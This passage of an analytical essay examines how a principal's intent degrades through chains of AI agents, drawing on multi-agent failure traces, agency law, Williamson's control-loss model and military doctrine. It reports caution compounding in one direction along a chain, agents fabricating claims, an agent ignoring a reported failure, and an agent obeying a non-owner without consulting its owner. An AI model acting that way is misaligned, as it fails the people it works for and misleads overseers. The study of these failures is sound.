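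Anthropic also tries to train its standards into every copy of Claude directly, so they don't depend on each agent passing them on to the next. For these standards, the arrangement resembles the proposal that every agent serve H directly, with Anthropic in H's place. If an orchestrator forgets to mention honesty, that omission alone won't make its subagents dishonest. But if training goes wrong, all the copies may have the same fault.

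When B reports back, treating its reports as information protects A from taking orders from its own subagents. It also lets A reject a correction. A should judge the report on its merits, but may judge it badly if it is confident about the apples. In the book searches, for example, an orchestrator rejected a correct date because it trusted its own.

All of this describes Anthropic's aims. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always meet them, and they expect to give more detailed guidance for systems made up of several AI models.

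### How caution could build up

One of these rules could cause errors to add up instead of cancelling. Claude should generally follow an operator's restrictive or unusual instruction if it could have a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. For example, an airline may tell Claude not to discuss the weather, probably because customers could mistake a remark about a storm for a forecast of delays. Claude should also be more wary of instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than of instructions to be more conservative.

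This is sensible for a single assistant, since wrongly following a restriction usually does less harm than wrongly lifting one. In a chain, however, agents will question mistaken restrictions less than mistaken permissions.

Suppose H is willing to spend €1,000 on a hotel, and the limit passes through ten intermediaries. Each passes it on either €50 too low or €50 too high, with equal probability. If nobody questions the figure, the final limit still averages €1,000. If subagents correct every overstatement but accept every understatement, the final limit averages €750, because on average five of the ten intermediaries understate it. The limit falls because subagents correct errors in only one direction, even though no agent is biased when it states the limit.

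Askell and colleagues do consider the risk of Claude being too cautious just as real as the risk of it being harmful, and they don't regard unhelpfulness as automatically safe. Tests would have to show whether that is enough to offset the tendency in a long chain. An intermediary could help by passing on the reason for a limit. If B knows that €750 is only A's guess at what H can afford, it has less reason to treat the figure as a rule.

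### What to send with the task

The failure records also give some evidence about what an intermediary should pass down. The simplest design sends only a rewritten task, which can fail completely, as the ten CaptainAgent runs show. Sending the user's question as well would have given those experts a chance to notice that they were working on something else. If this had fixed all ten runs, it would have prevented about 17% of CaptainAgent's traced failures and none of Magentic-One's, because no traced Magentic-One run went wrong at the start.

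That is probably too hopeful, because the experts would have had two versions of the task and might have trusted the manager's. The debates by Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents can stick to a wrong framing even without a manager. Sending the whole conversation, the opposite extreme, is also risky, because agents that inherited a long record of another agent's mistakes sometimes continued them.

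A summary of earlier decisions falls somewhere in between. In Yu and colleagues' simulated company, the later stages of approval tasks included such a summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79% of single approvals right. At that rate, it should have completed about half of the 20 multi-stage cases, which had two or three stages each, but it completed only seven. The summaries may have led it to carry earlier mistakes forward, but the cases may also have been harder in other ways, and 20 cases are too few to rule out bad luck.

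Access to independent evidence had a much clearer effect. When Pitre and colleagues let debating agents look up information, the failure rate on questions that needed several facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. This agrees with the result from information theory that reprocessing a message can't add information to it. For a question about H, the equivalent of a lookup is reading H's note or asking H.

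Wang and colleagues also had Claude assess which safeguards could have caught each failure. It estimated that an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74% of the failures, and that settling the terms of the task at the start could have caught 67%. Nobody has tested these estimates by repeating the runs with the safeguards in place. An independent judge would also need the user's original question, or it could make the same mistake as CaptainAgent's own checks.

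Claude chose recording where each claim came from as the most direct safeguard for 20 runs, more often than any other safeguard. In most of these runs, an agent had made something up, and a rule against storing claims without a source would have excluded it. Recording sources would also help at a handover. "H wrote 'oranges'" and "I think H likes oranges" can lead to the same purchase, but B can tell only from the second that there may be something to check.

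Restoring the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it.

### Goals that everyone can check

Anthropic's 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem avoided most of these problems because the researchers had fixed the goal in advance, with 60 formal statements and an automatic grader. If the lead agent had misdescribed a statement and a helper had proved the wrong thing, the grader would have checked the proof against the original statement and rejected it, whatever the lead believed. The mistake might have wasted hours, but the team could not have presented it as a success.

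The grader's corrections don't depend on any agent's beliefs, so a very large team can tolerate a lot of misunderstanding, because a wrong proof has to go back for more work.

A grader still depends on the statements it uses. If the researchers had written one down incorrectly, the agents could have proved the incorrect statement and the grader would have accepted the proof. Mathematicians can at least read 60 statements and compare them with what they meant.

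H could make only part of a holiday request checkable in this way. A program can confirm that the hotel costs less than €1,000, that the flights are on the right dates and that every booking is in the same city, but it can't easily confirm that H will like the place. A chain of agents could meet every condition and still book a hotel above a lively bar when H wanted a quiet place to sleep.

A could write a longer list for H, but the list would contain A's mistakes. If A believes that H loves nightlife, its test will give the hotel above the bar full marks. Adding more agents to check the result against that test would make everyone more confident without correcting the mistake.

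Checks also help only if agents act on the results. GPT-5.4 moved on to the next job even though the calendar system had clearly reported that its request failed. The grader in the Fermat experiment was harder to ignore, because the team's whole task was to satisfy it.

For most personal requests, only H can reliably grade the result, and H may not be able to do so until much later. H can reject the apples the same afternoon, but if A misunderstood how much risk H would accept in a pension, H might not find out for thirty years.

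## Evidence from human law and organisations

People also delegate tasks that only the person at the head of the chain can judge. Courts, firms and armies have dealt with the resulting mistakes for much longer than AI developers have.

### What an agent may reasonably believe

*Agency law* covers people who act for others, such as a broker who buys shares for a client. In the United States it is mostly state law made by judges, and courts widely rely on the American Law Institute's summary of it, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006).

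Under section 2.01, an agent has *actual authority* to do something if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wants it done. The belief must fit the principal's "manifestations", meaning anything the principal says or does that conveys a wish to the agent. If A is a person with actual authority to buy apples for H, H has to pay for them.

Suppose H wants oranges but writes "apples" by mistake, and A believes the note. A still has actual authority, because that depends on whether A's belief about what H wants is reasonable, not on whether it is true. If A had sincerely but carelessly guessed that H wanted apples, the belief would be unreasonable and A would lack actual authority. This makes the legal test closest to the evidence-relative definition of alignment.

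It is narrower because the agent must hold the belief, not just have evidence for it, and because the belief must rest on what the principal communicated. A survey showing that most people on H's street prefer oranges is evidence of what H prefers, but it doesn't give anyone authority to buy oranges for H.

Under section 3.09, authority also ends without a new instruction when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If A learns that H has become allergic to apples, the old note no longer authorises A to buy them.

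An agent also has *implied authority* to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who tells an agent to spend at most $100 sending a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m. One service charges $75 and another $95. If the cheaper one has had problems lately, the agent probably has the authority to choose the other. If the agent spends $150, it may have to pay the extra $50 itself.

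However, actual authority helps decide whether a purchase binds H, rather than whether the agent had good motives. An agent without actual authority can still bind H if H gave the shop good reason to think the agent had it. A separate duty, in section 8.08, covers how careful the agent must be.

### Who answers for a subagent

Section 3.15 of the Restatement defines a subagent as a person an agent appoints to do some of what the agent agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. For example, when a client asks a brokerage firm to buy shares, the firm is the client's agent and the employee who makes the trade is a subagent.

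The same section makes the subagent an agent of both the appointing agent and the principal. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that a subagent owes the principal the same duties the appointing agent does, and also owes duties to the appointing agent. So B owes loyalty to H directly, much as in the proposal that every agent serve H, and agency law doesn't rely on loyalty carrying over from one link to the next. But B must also follow lawful instructions from anyone H has designated, which would presumably include A.

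These duties can reach a subagent even if nobody mentions them. DeMott describes a case in which a shareholder pledged shares as security for a loan, and the lender used the bank Morgan Stanley as its agent to sell them. The shareholder accused the bank of using confidential information to bet against the shares. The court held that the lender's duty of confidentiality to the shareholder could bind the bank as a subagent, even though the lender and the bank had no confidentiality agreement.

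If A and B were people, these rules would suggest the following answers when H wants oranges but gets apples.

| What went wrong | Who answers to H |
| --- | --- |
| H wrote "apples" by mistake, and A and B reasonably relied on it | Nobody, so H bears the cost |
| A carelessly misread H's note, and B reasonably followed A's order | A |
| A ordered oranges, but B carelessly bought apples | A, for B's conduct, and B for breaching its own duties |
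| A ordered apples by mistake, and B knew H wanted oranges but told nobody | A, and probably B |

B is probably at fault in the last row because an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to its task. B had to mention H's shopping list even if it was obeying A.

States differ in some details. Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal as the original agent does, and the original agent isn't responsible to *third persons* for what the subagent does. That rule would matter if B damaged the shop, but it doesn't settle what A owes H.

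### How much of an intention survives a hierarchy

The law assigns the cost of a mistake but gives no idea of how often mistakes happen. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled a firm in which each level carries out only a fraction α of what the level above intends. In a firm with n levels, the share of the top manager's intentions that reaches the bottom is

α^(n−1).

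If α is 0.9 and the firm has five levels, the share is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. This is the same calculation as in the product model. Williamson held that control would weaken even if everyone had the same objectives, so honest misunderstanding is enough to cause the loss.

He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Bartlett noted that people in such chains may be quite satisfied that they have passed on everything important.

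Adding a level lets a firm employ more people but reduces what it gets from each of them. If every manager supervises s people, Williamson's profit formula can be rearranged as

profit = s^(n−1) × [(P − r)α^(n−1) − w₀s/(s − β)].

Here P is the price of a product, r is its cost apart from wages, w₀ is a production worker's wage, and β is the ratio of each level's wage to that of the level below. If s is 10, P − r is 2, w₀ is 1, β is 1.5 and α is 0.9, the most profitable firm has five levels and 10,000 production workers. A sixth level would cut its profit by two-thirds, and a seventh would make it lose money.

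The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller disputed Williamson's account, arguing that errors add rather than multiply along the chain of command and that a well-monitored firm could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) defend Williamson against them in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Whether errors add or multiply makes little difference in a short chain. With a 10% loss at each of four handovers, the total loss is 40% if losses add and 34% if they multiply.

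The disagreement about monitoring matters more. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that monitoring can't make a copy more faithful than the original. That is true of a message, but monitoring can still correct the result, because H can look in the bag and send B back to the shop.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that loss of control doesn't limit how many levels a firm can have if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work. The possibility of being checked can deter employees from slacking off, but it doesn't help with an intermediary that sincerely believes H likes apples unless a check catches the mistake.

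Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated a boss and a completely honest worker. The boss's orders lose a little in transmission, and so do the worker's reports, which the boss needs for the next round of orders. In eight of ten runs, control suddenly collapsed within 100 decisions. In the other two, it collapsed when they extended the simulation.

But this result depends heavily on how much damage poor requests are assumed to do. In an earlier version of the simulation, the quality of the worker's reports was proportional to the quality of the boss's requests, and control never collapsed. The researchers thought this was unrealistic, so they raised request quality to the power of 1.2, which makes poor requests do more damage. They had some grounds for the change, because experiments suggest that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. Still, the simulation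 can't show that collapse is inevitable in real firms.

*Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* (1978) used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to study how managers supervise. The practice of judging people by their results passed down through three levels with relatively little loss. Supervision of how people worked showed almost no consistency between levels, apparently because it depended on local conditions. The study didn't measure whether staff understood what the top managers wanted, but it suggests that an order like "spend at most €1,000" will be passed down more accurately than advice on how to choose a hotel.

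*Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2004) tested a later version of Williamson's theory on 784 large American manufacturers. Most of the predicted disadvantages of size, such as managers becoming insulated from reality, appeared in the data. The exception was distorted communication, which Canbäck measured by the number of levels in the hierarchy. Its effect on performance was statistically inconclusive. This isn't strong evidence against Williamson, because the number of levels is a crude measure and firms that communicate well may be able to manage with more levels.

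*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses Williamson's model to explore possible remedies in simulated organisations with three to 11 levels. The remedies include mentoring, a second hierarchy alongside the first, and stronger ties between managers and their direct subordinates. A mentor or a second hierarchy can give someone a source of information besides their own boss.

### Stating the commander's intent

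Armies use a similar remedy. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, tells commanders to state their *intent*, meaning the purpose of an operation and the result they want. Subordinates can then adapt how they carry out an order if circumstances change. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who thought commanders should issue only essential orders and leave the tactical details to the people on the spot.

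The manual recommends understanding the commander's intent two levels up. A company commander, for instance, should know what both the battalion commander and the brigade commander want. In the fruit errand, B would know H's purpose as well as A's order. If the shop had no apples and B knew that H was making a fruit salad, B could buy pears without asking.

*ADP 6-0* recommends this to keep units working together and to let them act on their own initiative, but it could also catch misunderstandings by the officer in between. Suppose a chain has ten handovers, each of which goes wrong 5% of the time, and the next agent down catches four in five of those mistakes because it knows the intent two levels up. The last agent has no one below it to catch its mistakes. If the agents never "correct" a good order, the chain succeeds 0.99⁹ × 0.95, or about 87%, of the time, compared with 60% without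 the checks.

Only the next agent down can catch each mistake. If A misreads H and B misses it, the agent below B sees only what A and B want, and both now want apples. So in a long chain, H's intent has to reach every agent. A paper from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly calls for a thorough understanding of the commander's intent "at every level of command". It also matters who states the intent. If A summarises H's purpose as "to have apples", B learns nothing that could reveal the mistake.

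There is little evidence that the practice works. *ADP 6-0* asserts that subordinates who understand the intent are far more likely to use initiative well, but this is a claim in a manual, not a test result. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck, then a lieutenant colonel, reported a study of how four American combat battalions communicated intent and called the findings "sobering". Confusion remained even though intent had been part of Army doctrine for some time. Few people had studied how well officers communicate it.

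Under *ADP 6-0*, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Even after stating their intent, they answer for what their subordinates do, including mistakes, much as A answers to H for what B does.

### What carries over to AI agents

These legal rules don't bind A and B if they are AIs. According to Kleinberger (2011), a computer program cannot be a legal agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. The Restatement likewise defines a subagent as a person.

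Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that changing the definition wouldn't solve the problem. A human agent who makes a careless mistake can lose money or a reputation, but an AI has neither, so the threat of liability can't make it more careful. If A is an AI, "A answers to H" has no practical meaning unless a person or a company is accountable for what A does. They want the law to share liability among the companies that train, host and build AI agents.

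They also point out that agency law treats each link in a chain as one principal and one agent. But an AI's behaviour depends on the company that trained it, the developer who built the product and the person or AI that prompts it. This makes it unclear who counts as the principal in real cases, unlike in the fruit errand, where B simply acts for A.

Developers could still use the legal standard to train or test an AI on whether its beliefs about its principal are reasonable. Riedl and Desai see implied authority and AI alignment as ways of handling the same problem, which is that nobody can write instructions that cover everything. But it isn't always clear what is reasonable. They mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. During a bird-flu shortage, even a careful human shopper might have been unsure whether to buy expensive eggs or come home without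 any. Cheong and colleagues note that AI agents have no professional standard of care to settle such questions.

An AI may also recognise what it should do but still not do it. In a case that Cheong and colleagues cite, someone other than an agent's owner asked it to do something with its files. The agent recognised that it should consult the owner first, but complied without asking.

A broker's employee can usually look up a client's file or phone the client, but an AI subagent may have no way to reach H, and may not even know that H exists. Giving it a duty to H would then achieve little. Developers could let subagents ask H questions, but a team like Anthropic's, with 999 helpers, would need some way to combine the questions, because H could face 999 of them if each helper asked just one.

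Cheap labour could also make longer chains attractive. In the earlier example of Williamson's model, halving all wages would raise the most profitable number of levels from five to 12, and the firm would then carry out only 31% of what its top manager intended. The numbers aren't realistic, because the firm would need 100 billion production workers and the price of its product would collapse long before it grew that large. But the example shows how an organisation can profit from cheap workers while doing less and less of what the person in charge wants.

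Finally, a second agent that checks H's note helps most if it makes different mistakes from A, but a copy of A will tend to repeat A's mistakes.

People who work together can also make the same mistakes. Military officers attend the same schools and learn the same doctrine, which helps them understand each other but may also lead them to misread an order in the same way. They have different experiences, though, whereas two copies of a model with the same prompt may differ only by chance. A developer could use a different model for B, but models trained on similar text may still make some of the same errors.
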